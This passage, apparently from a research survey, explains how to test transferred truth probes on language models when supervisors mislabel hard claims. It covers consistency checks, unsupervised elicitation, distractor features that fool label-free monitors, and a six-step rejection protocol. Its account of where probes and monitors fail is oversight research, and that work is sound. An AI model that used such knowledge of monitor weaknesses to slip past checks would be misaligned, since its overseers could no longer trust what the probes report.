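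Bakker and Louizos select one source instead of averaging. For each new model, they test every candidate probe on the other labelled models and choose the one with the highest average AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the maths probes from 0.752 to 0.780. On TruthfulQA with two options, the gain was much smaller, from 0.725 to 0.731. Selection could not help in Llama-3.2-3B, where every candidate had failed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the selected maths probe was still close to guessing. A probe's success in the labelled models is useful evidence only if the new model resembles them.

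Neither method removes a mistake that all the sources share. If every probe was trained on labels that mark a popular misconception as true, their average will also mark it as true. Selection can make this worse, because it uses the same faulty labels to choose among candidates. Sources are more independent if they come from different model families and are trained on different texts labelled by different people, though those people may still share false beliefs.

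### Checking answers against each other

A truth probe should give opposite scores to statements that contradict each other. The tester can check this on questions of any difficulty without knowing which statement is true.

A probe that detects only the word "not" will give every statement and its negation opposite scores and so pass on every pair. Pairs without an explicit denial are better, such as "the program always stops" and "the program can run forever". Even a good probe will fail on some pairs. If it places each statement on the correct side of its threshold 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the two statements will land on opposite sides in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of pairs.

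Failure on such pairs is good evidence against a probe. Passing is weak evidence for it, because the supervisor's beliefs could pass too.

Other researchers use consistency to produce labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the method that predicted the gender of blog authors but failed on poems about the sun, works as follows at large scale:

1. The model labels all the examples itself, and an algorithm resolves any contradictions.
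2. The researchers split the examples into parts, keeping logically related ones together.
3. They train the model on all parts but one, and use it to relabel the part left out.
4. They resolve contradictions again, do the same for every other part, and repeat the whole cycle.

The result is a set of labels that are consistent and predict one another well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability the model assigns to all its answers, so the pretrained model serves as the starting assumption about which answers are plausible. The paper argues that this is the best starting assumption available, because the model has learned from more data than any alternative. But the model learned largely from human writing, which contains many consistent mistakes.

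Canavan and colleagues' tests show how easily methods can pick up a feature other than truth. They gave models correct and incorrect maths solutions and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distracting feature is to the model.

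The label-free methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. None reached an AUROC above 0.75 when 99 or 100 percent of the computer commands used for training were safe. Monitors usually face this imbalance because most of their inputs are harmless. The methods were also nearly as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden until they cause serious harm, because people use these methods where they can't check the answers.

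Consistency is more useful for rejecting a finished probe than for training one. Training without labels is attractive mainly because the probe can learn from the hard questions directly, but in Mallen and colleagues' experiments this made the probe worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, but only 15 percent after training on everything. It was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, using a variety of prompt templates reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67 percent to about zero, while the share for ordinary logistic regression rose from 63 to 70 percent.

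### A protocol for one truth probe

Suppose a tester wants to use a transferred truth probe on claims about whether programs contain security flaws. Supervisors can label easy programs reliably but misjudge about 10 percent of the hard ones.

The tester should write down what would count as failure before looking at any results. Alpman and Altun did this for sixteen evaluations. They suspected, for example, that probes transfer badly when they depend on directions that the anchor texts cover poorly. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.50 to support this explanation, found 0.01, and dropped it. Without the threshold, they might have kept looking for a subset of tasks in which the explanation worked.

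The tester first freezes the probe, its sign, the map, the layer and the threshold. The numbers in the table are examples, which a tester would adjust based on how serious a mistake would be.

| Step | Test | Reject the probe if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy claims | Score 600 claims with certain labels | Its AUROC is no higher than a text-only classifier's, or fails to beat 95% of 200 random vectors sent through the same map |
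| 2. Consistency | Score 500 pairs of hard claims, exactly one of which must be true in each pair | Fewer than 75% of pairs fall on opposite sides of the threshold |
| 3. Rising difficulty | Score 300 labelled claims at each of four levels | It keeps less than 60% of the native d′ at the top level, or the share falls by more than 20 points on the way up |
| 4. Planted mistakes | Train a copy of the strong model to repeat known supervisor errors, and score the claims that it gets wrong | Its AUROC for the truth is below 0.75 |
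| 5. Independent sources | Transfer probes from two other model families, built from different texts and labels | Its scores correlate with either probe's at less than 0.5 on unlabelled hard claims |
| 6. Later results | Record scores for 400 hard claims, then have specialists test the programs exhaustively | It matches the result on fewer than 26 of the 40 claims that the supervisors misjudged |

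The tests that need the least compute and time come first, so that a bad probe fails before anyone trains a copy of the strong model or waits months for results. The consistency test comes early because it needs no labels, though passing it is only weak evidence that the probe is sound. The fifth step can reject a sound probe if one of the other two probes is bad. The tester accepts that risk because nothing at that stage shows which probe is wrong.

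Only the last step compares the probe with the truth on the hard claims it is meant for. It counts only the claims the supervisors got wrong, because on the other 360 their beliefs match the truth. A probe that matches the truth 80 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of failing this step. A probe that matches the supervisors' beliefs 80 percent of the time has almost no chance of passing, and one that answers at random has about a 4 percent chance.

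Requiring six passes also rejects some good probes. If the tests are independent and a good probe has a 95 percent chance of passing each one, it has only a 74 percent chance of passing all six. The tester can repair a rejected probe, but the new version needs testing on new claims, because the old ones influenced the repair. If the exhaustive tests reveal only 12 supervisor mistakes instead of 40, the sixth step is inconclusive, and the tester has to collect more claims before using the probe.
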